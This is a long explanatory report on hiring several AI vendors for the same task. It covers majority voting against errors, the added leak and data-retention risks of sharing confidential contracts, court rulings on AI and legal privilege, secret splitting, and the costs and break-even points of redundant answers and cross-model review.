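The result shows that voting can control random errors over a very long task, but the puzzle suits voting unusually well. Each step has one right answer, the prompt supplies the strategy, and the position fits in a few lines of text. All the votes came from one model, so the experiment tested repeated sampling, not separate vendors. Moving a disk has no effect outside the text, so the model could safely answer each step as often as necessary.

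Even there, errors were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain. Discarding those answers reduced these shared errors, but one step in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting. If one step in 1,000 leads every vendor to the same mistake, voting can't raise the success rate of a 100-step task above about 90%. Comparing the final answers would not reveal the mistake either, because every vendor would have continued from the same wrong result.

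To use this method with outside vendors, the company has to divide the job into steps itself, send each step as a separate task and pass on the winning result. This is practical for a payment run on 100 late invoices, where the vendors can vote on each invoice's due date, number of days and interest. It is much harder for a supplier report, where each search depends on what the last one found.

A step that acts on the outside world, such as paying an invoice, can't run several times, so the vendors should vote on the payment details and one program should pay. The company should also leave all the payments until the end of the run, so that if it notices a mistake on the last invoice, it can correct the others before any money has left its account.

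## What does a confidential task reveal to several vendors?

Any number of vendors can read a contract without placing a duplicate order, but each of them ends up with a copy of it. Redundant delegation copies the secret along with the work, and the client can't cancel what a vendor has already read. If each of n vendors leaks the file with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

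If each of n vendors independently has a probability p of leaking the task, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With three vendors at 1% each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, almost three times the risk of using one vendor. If the third vendor is less careful and has a 5% risk, the total rises to 6.9%.

The 1% is invented, and a client rarely has figures for its own vendors. The risk also depends on who else handles the file. Suppose all three vendors keep their files with the same cloud company, which accounts for 0.6 points of each vendor's 1%. The client then faces that part of the risk once instead of three times, and the chance of a leak falls to about 1.8%. Hidden subcontractors increase the risk. If each vendor passes the file to two subcontractors that also leak 1% of the time, nine companies hold it and the chance rises to 8.6%.

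Choosing vendors that share no suppliers therefore makes the vote more reliable, but it also increases the number of places from which the file can leak.

### What the question gives away

A company's request can reveal its plans as well as the contents of the file. When the company asks whether clause 14 of a supply contract lets it leave early, the vendor learns that it is thinking of leaving. If the contract renews in January and the question arrives in October, the vendor can also guess when the company will decide. If the company requests a report on a new supplier, the vendor learns the likely replacement. All of this would be useful to the current supplier in the next price negotiation, and that supplier may be a customer of the same vendor. Some vendors also compete with their clients. A software company that sends its source code to three coding vendors gives it to three companies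 that could build a similar product.

Research tasks spread the information further because the agent sends out searches. When a model uses Google Search, Google stores queries derived from the prompt for up to three days, and the customer can't switch this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns that website owners may keep a record of the pages its agents fetch.

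Even the structure of the form that a company asks a vendor to fill in can reveal confidential information. Anthropic stores this structure for up to 24 hours and tells health customers to keep patient data out of it. OpenAI treats it as system data, which it may store outside the region the customer has chosen. The company should therefore avoid field names that give away its plans, such as "reason for leaving the supplier".

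If the company has an outside model merge three reports, the model's owner may also get a copy of the secret. With four holders instead of three, the risk in the first example rises from 2.97% to 3.9%. The owner may also see one vendor's methods in that vendor's report, which the vendor's contract may forbid the company to share.

### What the model companies promise

Many vendors rent their base models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so those companies' terms also apply to the client's data. All three promise not to train on business customers' data without permission, but they differ in how long they keep it.

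| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | up to 30 days | up to 30 days in abuse logs | caches of up to 24 hours for its own models |
| Requests that safety software flags | up to 2 years | longer than 30 days if needed to prevent harm | up to 90 days |
| Agent products | Managed Agents: until the customer deletes the transcript | Agents service: until the customer deletes the data | Deep Research: 7 days |

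The 30-day period for Anthropic comes from its *How long do you store my organization's data*, but *API and data retention* states that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, except for its newest models. A client that cares about the difference should get the retention period written into its contract.

Google staff may read flagged prompts, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* (Google Cloud). According to the same page, when customers rent certain rival companies' models through Google, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the customer gets an exemption. If one vendor rents an Anthropic model through Google and another rents an OpenAI model the same way, Google's logs could hold two copies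 of the same contract.

Under a zero-retention agreement, the model company stores no prompts or answers once it has returned a response, with some exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety checks. OpenAI keeps images that may show child abuse, which the law requires it to report.

The newest models are a further exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of storage by default for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on the grounds that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for internal use, and Anthropic is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI instead offers zero retention for its newest models, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026). Its software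 looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only a short alert. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model after written notice.

The largest gap in zero-retention agreements concerns agents. None of the three products in the table's last row offers zero retention, because a long task needs a stored record of what the agent has done. The agreements suit a single question and answer much better than the multi-step work that clients give to vendors. They also don't cover data that an agent sends to outside tools, which falls under those tools' own policies.

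The vendor signs these agreements, and the client isn't a party to them. The vendor can keep its own copy of the contract for years even if its model supplier keeps nothing. The company should ask each vendor how long it stores files, which model company and cloud it uses, and whether its zero-retention setting covers the service that will handle the task.

### When a court stops the deletion

A vendor can't always keep a promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright suit by The New York Times and other news publishers, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). In June a district judge refused to change the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

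According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as business customers who used OpenAI's API without zero retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers with zero retention, whose data OpenAI had not stored.

OpenAI's general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under a second order with the same title (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in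 IP Suit* (2026).

The customers whose records were no longer deleted had no part in the dispute. A client with three vendors faces this risk from lawsuits against any of them or against the companies that supply their models. Zero retention protects against this, because a court can't order a company to preserve a record it never made.

### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Sharing a secret with a vendor can also weaken the client's legal right to it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and EU law has a similar condition. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a California federal court rejected a claim to trade secrets that the plaintiff had developed with ChatGPT. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) explains that she had shared them with a company that had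 no duty to keep them confidential. A Moscow court took a similar view when it upheld the dismissal of an employee who had put internal data into a public chatbot, according to REVERA's *Uploading a Report to an AI Chatbot*.

Neither case means that every use of AI destroys a secret. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on the terms of use. Running a model locally lowers the risk, as do contracts that forbid training on the customer's data, limit human review, and give the customer rights to deletion and audits. OpenAI's business terms leave ownership of inputs and outputs with the customer, but owning the data does not keep it secret. With several vendors, the weakest contract matters most, because two strict agreements would do little for the company if it had given the same price list to a third vendor that promised nothing.

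Legal privilege, which keeps a client's discussions with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands, raises a similar problem. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Heppner, who was accused of fraud, had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his defence. Judge Rakoff let prosecutors read them because Claude is not a lawyer and the privacy policy allowed Anthropic to collect the conversations, train on them and disclose them to others. Heppner had also acted on his own initiative, and Rakoff noted that the ruling might have been different if his lawyer had directed him to use Claude.

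Six weeks later, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court protected the AI-assisted preparation of a man representing himself. It was stricter about the other side's confidential documents. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) reports that the parties could put them into an AI tool only if a contract barred the provider from training on them and from sharing them except as needed to deliver the service. These are decisions by individual lower courts, and others may disagree. But a company with a legal dispute should let its lawyer choose the vendors before it asks three of them about clause 14.

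Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files on his own drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent read them there. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge, in a ruling of 2 December 2026, counted the access as submitting the files. The court's order had required Tillman to certify beforehand that he could delete the material from the AI tool, and he admitted that he couldn't vouch for the provider's storage and backups. Under a similar order, a client using three opaque vendors would have to certify deletion for each one, including by subcontractors it may never have heard of.

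### Duties that grow with each vendor

The supplier's contract contains the names and phone numbers of its staff, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. Vendors that handle the data on its behalf are processors, and the company needs a written contract with each of them. This contract must limit the vendor to the company's instructions, bind the vendor's staff to confidentiality, allow audits, and require the vendor to delete or return the data when the service ends.

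The vendor needs the client's permission to bring in subcontractors and must hold them to the same duties. If three vendors each use a model company and a cloud company, the client signs three contracts but has nine companies to track, or fewer if the vendors share suppliers. The list can change even when the model doesn't. For example, when a vendor uses Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is the processor for the model, but when it uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the processor is Amazon.

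Each added vendor also increases the company's other duties. Every route that takes data outside the EU needs a legal safeguard. If a vendor loses the data, it must tell the company without undue delay, and the company normally has 72 hours after learning of the loss to notify the authority. The regulation limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires, so the company should be able to explain why it needed a second and third copy. A vendor that trains on the data for its own benefit becomes a controller, and the company then needs a legal basis for handing the data over.

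US health data requires a similar agreement with each vendor. Anthropic offers one for its API, but the agreement doesn't cover Managed Agents. The company should also read its own contract with the supplier, since many commercial contracts let a party show their text only to its professional advisers.

### Removing names and sending less

Before sending the contract, the company can replace the supplier's name with "Supplier A", keep the list of codes, and put the real names back into the answers. This works for clause 14, whose meaning seldom depends on who signed it, but not for the supplier report, which requires searching for lawsuits under the supplier's real name. It also doesn't hide the company's identity, since each vendor knows its own customers. Other details in the contract, such as a delivery address in a small town with one cardboard mill, may still identify the supplier.

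Suppose the contract names the supplier 40 times and the software that removes the names catches each one 99% of the time. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, and all three vendors would receive any name it missed. A person should check the text before it goes out. Under EU law, the coded text is still personal data for the company, which can link the codes back to people, so most of the company's duties remain.

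Sending less text is often safer than sending altered text. The company can send clause 14 and the definitions it relies on, and leave out the prices. But if it also leaves out something that matters, such as a later amendment, all the vendors would agree on a wrong answer.

The vendors can write the interest function without seeing real data. They receive only the specification, and the company runs their programs on its real invoices in its own sandbox. The company can hire one vendor to write the full supplier report and ask a second only about a doubtful claim, such as whether the supplier is a party to a particular court case. This hides the company's reasons for asking from the second vendor, but it gives up the chance that the second vendor finds something the first missed.

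### A second opinion that stays in-house

The company could also get its second opinion from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the comparison sends no extra copy of the task outside the company. The local model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the vendor's. Suppose it answers 80% of the yes-or-no contract questions correctly, the vendor's model answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74% of the questions and are both wrong on 2%, so 2.7% of the answers they agree on are wrong. With two outside vendors at 90%, that share would fall to 1.2%, and the lawyer would read 18% of the questions instead of 26%. The company would also have to pay for the hardware to run the local model.

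The company could go further and have two different local models answer every question, sending out only the questions on which they disagree. If each model is right 80% of the time and they err independently, 68% of the questions stay in-house, but 5.9% of the answers the models agree on are wrong. That error rate is higher if the models share errors, and a vendor that doesn't disclose its model might even be running the same open-weight model as the company.

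A task is local only if both the files and the model are on the user's own hardware. No stored copy of Tillman's files left his drive, but the agent that read them relied on a provider's systems. Running an open-weight model on a rented server means the server's owner could also leak the files.

Protected hardware reduces that last risk. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and the client sends the key to its file only after checking that the fingerprint matches the program it expects. This protects against a cloud operator who tries to read the file, unless somebody finds a flaw in the chip. It doesn't stop a program written to save the contract or send parts of it to a search engine. The client, or somebody it trusts, has to inspect the program first, which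 an opaque vendor may not allow.

### Splitting the secret

The company might give each vendor only part of the contract. The table shows how this affects the comparison, assuming the contract divides into equal parts and each vendor has an independent 1% chance of leaking.

| Arrangement | Share each vendor sees | Answers per part | Chance that a given part leaks | Chance that anything leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
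| 1 vendor, whole contract | all | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 vendors, whole contract | all | 3 | 2.97% | 2.97% |
| 3 vendors, each part to one | a third | 1 | 1% | 2.97% |
| 3 vendors, each part to two | two thirds | 2 | 1.99% | 2.97% |
| 9 vendors, each part to three | a third | 3 | 2.97% | 8.6% |

Splitting a confidential task among vendors limits how much a single leak reveals. But a part sent to three vendors is as exposed as it would be if they had all received the whole task, and using nine vendors to get three answers per part makes at least one leak more likely. If each part goes to only one vendor, the company has nothing to compare. Many questions also can't be split, since interpreting clause 14 of a contract, for example, may depend on a definition in clause 2.

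Cryptographers have a stronger way to split a secret, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the company wants to add two confidential amounts, 30 and 20. It hides the first in the line 30 + 4x and the second in the line 20 + 7x, choosing the slopes at random. Vendor 1 receives the values at x = 1, which are 34 and 27, vendor 2 receives the values at x = 2, and so on. Each vendor adds its two numbers. The sums are 61, 72, 83 and 94, which lie on the line 50 + 11x, and the company reads off the total, 50, at x = 0. Two vendors that pool their numbers could recover the amounts, but one vendor alone can't. (A real system works with remainders after division by a large prime number, since with ordinary numbers 34 would hint that the secret is near 30.)

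This method can also correct a wrong answer. If vendor 3 returns 90 instead of 83, the other three sums still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the four points. In general, if it takes k vendors to recover the secret and f vendors may return wrong results, the company needs

n ≥ k + 2f

vendors. The true curve fits at least n − f of the results, while a false one can fit at most k − 1 honest results and f wrong ones, so the true curve always fits more if n is at least k + 2f. When k is 1, every vendor holds the whole secret, and the formula gives the 2f + 1 vendors of an ordinary majority vote. Each extra vendor that a thief would have to corrupt costs the company one more vendor to hire.

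Numbers split this way can still be added, but addition doesn't require a language model. A language model can't work out what clause 14 means from a list of random-looking numbers. Methods exist for running a model on data that stays encrypted or split throughout, but they are far too slow for a large model doing a long task. For a vote on the meaning of a contract, k is therefore 1, because each vendor must know enough to answer alone, and any one of them could leak that information.

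## What does redundancy cost, and how can it be cut?

A company that sends a contract question to two vendors pays two fees. It also pays for the comparison and for a person to settle disagreements, and it waits longer for an answer. Suppose each vendor charges $2 a question. If the two are like the correlated pair described earlier, each right 90% of the time with an error correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 9% of questions. If a lawyer charges $40 to settle each disagreement, the average question costs $4 in vendor fees and $3.60 in lawyer's time.

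### What vendors charge

A single answer from a model is cheap. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a 2,000-token answer about a 20,000-token contract costs $0.24. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the same number of tokens costs $0.30 with GPT-6 Astra, $0.06 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.003 with GPT-6 Luna. A vendor adds its own costs and profit, so the $2 fee is only a plausible guess.

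Agents that work in many steps cost more. The figures in the table come from Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* and Anthropic's *Code Review*.

| Task | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Research report (Deep Research) | about $1–3 | most within 20 minutes |
| More thorough report (Deep Research Max) | about $3–7 | most within 20 minutes |
| Review of a code change (Code Review) | $15–25 on average | 20 minutes on average |

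Three ordinary reports on the cardboard supplier would therefore cost between $3 and $9, far less than paying a manager to spend an hour reading them.

Comparing short answers costs almost nothing, but combining reports requires a model. Lee and colleagues' aggregator added 5.7% to the cost of eight runs. If the aggregator cost the same with three runs, it would add about 15%.

### Why the same task can cost twice as much

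An agent decides how much to read, and at each step its model rereads the whole history of the job. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that history, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total over 50 steps and 10.1 million over 100, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading. Model companies give a large discount on text the model has just read. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for it instead of $8. Even with that discount, the reading would cost about $1.29 for 50 steps and $3.58 for 100.

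Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), which used ten runs per task, reports that the most expensive run typically cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest.

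Bai and colleagues found that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while the more expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved. The vendor with the largest bill is therefore not necessarily the most careful.

The client also can't easily predict the bill. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use beforehand, the estimates were too low, and their correlation with the real figures was at most 0.39. Clearer instructions may not make the bill more predictable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that the way a task was described had no measurable effect on how much the cost varied between runs. Giving an agent less to read can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*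 (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

Using several vendors raises the chance that at least one job runs up a very large bill. If each vendor has a 5% chance of a runaway job, three vendors have a 14% chance of at least one. On Google's developer forum, Nicholas_Borg, in *Deep-research-max-preview-04-2026 consuming millions more tokens than it should?*, described a report that used 23 million tokens and cost about $133, against Google's estimate of $3 to $7. This is one user's account, and the user suspected a billing error. The client can set a spending cap or agree on a fixed fee, although a vendor on a fixed fee earns more by doing less.

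### A third vendor only when two disagree

A client that wants a majority of three seldom needs all three answers. It can ask two vendors first. If they agree, the third vendor can't change the result, so the client saves the fee. If they disagree, the client asks the third, and on a yes-or-no question that answer decides. The result is always the same as a vote among all three, and the average number of answers the client buys is

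2 + d

where d is the share of questions on which the first two vendors disagree. With a disagreement rate of 9%, the company buys 2.09 answers per question instead of 3 and pays $4.18 instead of $6. The rule also works with more than two possible answers. The third vendor may then give a third answer, but a full vote would have ended in the same three-way split.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, extend the rule to larger groups. The client stops as soon as the leading answer has more votes than the second-place answer could reach if every remaining vendor voted for it. With nine voters, the client can ask five at once and add one at a time if they are not unanimous. In tests with nine models from seven companies on five sets of questions, the average number of models asked fell from 9 to 5.84 and the number of tokens fell by 44%. Accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

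The method queries the most reliable models first, measuring reliability by how often a model agreed with past group answers on similar questions. A model that shares the group's mistakes would therefore look reliable. That does little harm here, because the order affects how many models the client pays for, not which answer is chosen.

Other rules stop sooner and accept a small chance of a different result. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no votes, the error rate with early stopping can't exceed the full vote's error rate plus the share of questions on which the two results differ. If a full vote is wrong on 6% of questions and early stopping changes 1% of the results, at most 7% of the early results are wrong. *BARS* (2026) compares several such rules, including one that stops when a set number of answers in a row match. It also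 proposes a rule that keeps to a fixed budget and may return no answer, which a client could treat as a reason to escalate.

### Switching models when answers are inconsistent

*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSwitch, a method that combines repeated sampling with a change of model. With a budget of 16 answers and two models, the first model answers eight times. If all eight answers match, the method accepts that answer. Otherwise the second model also answers eight times, and a vote among all 16 decides, giving more weight to models that are consistent or have done well before. If the votes counted equally and ties went to the first model, skipping the second model would never change the result, because its eight votes could at most tie the first model's eight.

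ModelSwitch used 34% fewer answers than the full budget on average across six sets of questions, and 43% fewer on grade-school maths. It was also more accurate than using the whole budget on one model. On the MathBench questions, sixteen answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.3%, while sixteen split between Gemini and GPT-4o mini raised it to 79.7%. Chen and colleagues also report 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, which is 10.2 points above the best single model. This comparison favours ModelSwitch, which could use up to fifteen answers from three models, while the single model answered once.

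These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent when they are wrong. ModelSwitch relies on consistent answers being right, and Ding's tests of GPT-4.1 showed how badly that can fail. When the first vendor repeats the same mistake, the client never gets an answer from the second. Eight answers per vendor are affordable for a contract question at $0.06 each, but not for a code review at $20.

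### Saving money can cost time

Asking vendors in turn takes longer than asking them all at once. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) tested rules that stop early within a budget of sixteen answers. The rules saved calls and rarely changed the result, but all were slower than sending the sixteen requests at once.

When all the vendors start together, the client has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose each has an 80% chance of finishing a report within 20 minutes, independently of the others. The chance that all three finish in time is 51%, but the chance that at least two do is 90%. For short answers, the client can shorten the wait by asking three vendors and stopping when two answers match, though by then it has paid for most of the third vendor's work.

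With the third-on-disagreement rule, the client waits for a second round on only 9% of questions. If every vendor takes exactly 20 minutes, the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 21.8. If the lawyer takes an eight-hour working day to answer, sending 9% of questions to the lawyer adds 43 minutes to the average wait.

### When does a second vendor pay for itself?

A single vendor costs $2 a question and leaves 10% of the answers wrong. If each undetected error costs the company L dollars, the total is 2 + 0.1L. With two vendors and a lawyer who always finds the truth, fees and reviews come to $7.60, and both vendors are wrong together on 5.5% of questions, so the total is 7.6 + 0.055L. The two totals are equal when

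L = 5.6 / 0.045 = $124

The second vendor is worth hiring if an undetected error costs more than that. For any two equally accurate vendors on yes-or-no questions, the break-even loss is

L = 2R + F / ((1 − ρ) × q × (1 − q))

where R is the price of a review, F the second vendor's fee plus the cost of comparing, q each vendor's error rate and ρ their error correlation. The bottom of the fraction is the share of questions on which the first vendor is wrong and the second is right. The opposite happens equally often, so the lawyer reads two disputed questions for every error that the second vendor exposes. This explains the 2R. Even if the second vendor worked for nothing, an error would have to cost more than $80 to justify the lawyer's time.

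The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| None | $124 |
| Independent errors | $102 |
| Error correlation of 0.75 | $169 |
| Both vendors right 80% of the time | $105 |
| Both vendors right 98% of the time | $284 |
| Fee of $20 | $524 |
| Review costs $10 | $64 |
| Review costs $200 | $444 |
| Lawyer wrong on 10% of the disputed questions | $156 |

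For these cheap questions, the cost of review matters more than the fee or the correlation, but for agent work at $20 a task, the fee matters most. Redundancy is also harder to justify when vendors are more accurate, because the company pays the same fee to find fewer errors.

Two vendors also stop being worth hiring once an error costs more than $589. Above that, it is cheaper to hire no vendors and have the lawyer read every question, which costs $40 per question and leaves no errors. Correlation between the vendors' errors affects this upper limit much more than the lower one. With independent errors, two vendors are worth hiring when an error costs between $102 and $2,880. At a correlation of 0.75, the range shrinks to between $169 and $441, and above about 0.93 a second vendor is never worth hiring.

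### Should a third vendor or the lawyer settle it?

Asking a third vendor costs $2 and asking the lawyer costs $40, so the company saves $38 on each disputed question by asking the vendor. But it then accepts the vendor's mistakes. Suppose the vendor is right on 90% of disputed questions, as it would be if vendors either share an error completely or answer independently.

| Arrangement | Fees and reviews | Wrong answers accepted | Cheapest when an error costs |
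|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | $2.00 | 10% | under $61 |
| Two vendors, a third if they disagree | $4.18 | 6.4% | $61–$380 |
| Two vendors, the lawyer if they disagree | $7.60 | 5.5% | $380–$589 |
| Lawyer reads everything | $40.00 | 0% | over $589 |

Disputed questions are often hard, though, and a third vendor may do much worse on them. When Kota's three models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. At that rate, the arrangement with a third vendor would accept 9.3% wrong answers, hardly better than one vendor, and would never be the cheapest of the four arrangements. The company should measure how often the third vendor is right on disputed questions before letting it decide them.

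### Other uses of the same money

The company could instead hire one better vendor. In the base example, a vendor that was right 94.5% of the time would leave as many errors as two vendors and a lawyer, and would be the better choice at any fee below $7.60. The company would also avoid the delay and the second copy of its contract. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, which adds $0.24 for the contract question.

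A more expensive vendor isn't always better. Of the eight models that Bai and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2 cost the most and solved the fewest problems, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well at low cost. The models ranked the same by token use on easy and hard problems, so the difference came from how the models worked. A client should compare vendors by the cost of a finished task, because the price per token can be misleading.

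Another option is to buy several answers from the best vendor, which can be cheaper than buying one from each of several vendors. After Claude Fable 5.2 has read a contract once, a second answer costs about $0.08 instead of $0.24, because the model company charges less for text it has stored. But repeated answers usually improve accuracy only slightly, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, nine answers from the best model raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.8% and used about nine times the tokens. Nine different models reached 87.0%, and with early stopping they used slightly fewer tokens than the nine repeated answers.

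Repetition helps more with long research tasks, if something better than a vote combines the results. Lee and colleagues' aggregator, which reads the runs' logs, raised the average score of the small model GLM-4.7-Flash from 30.0 with one run to 47.9 with eight. Majority voting, which worked only on the three sets of tasks with single short answers, raised the average to 32.8. A client with access to the logs may therefore do better with one vendor and a good aggregator than with a vote among several vendors whose logs it can't see.

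A cheap open-weight model can give a second opinion for almost nothing, but it raises more false alarms. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, the vendor is right 90% of the time, and their errors again have a correlation of 0.5. They then disagree on 14% of questions, and the lawyer's time costs $5.60 a question, the same as a second good vendor adds in fees and reviews. But the cheap model reveals a vendor error on only 2% of questions, compared with 4.5% for the good vendor, so the break-even loss is $280 instead of $124. The cheap model makes more sense when disagreements are cheap to check, for example by looking up the answer in a register.

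### One model reviewing another

The client can buy the work once and pay a second model to check it for mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). A review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

The second company's model may have helped only because it was a stronger reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which is another reason to be wary of a very cheap second reviewer. Claude was better at finding errors in the code, while the other companies' models were better with the tutorials.

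The mixed pair's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Song matched the reviews to the planted errors with a program that relied partly on Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 reviews by Claude in the main comparison were in English. In other runs, the mixed pairs found as little as 44.7% of the errors.

A review usually costs less than a second version of the work, but it leaves more for a person to check. Only 28.6% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, so the reader had to go through about 3.5 findings for each match, compared with two disputed questions per exposed error in the contract example. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors that Song did not plant. Each finding points to a particular line, which a programmer can check faster than a lawyer can reread a clause. Anthropic's Code Review also checks each finding against how the code behaves, and the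 $15 to $25 the client pays includes this step.
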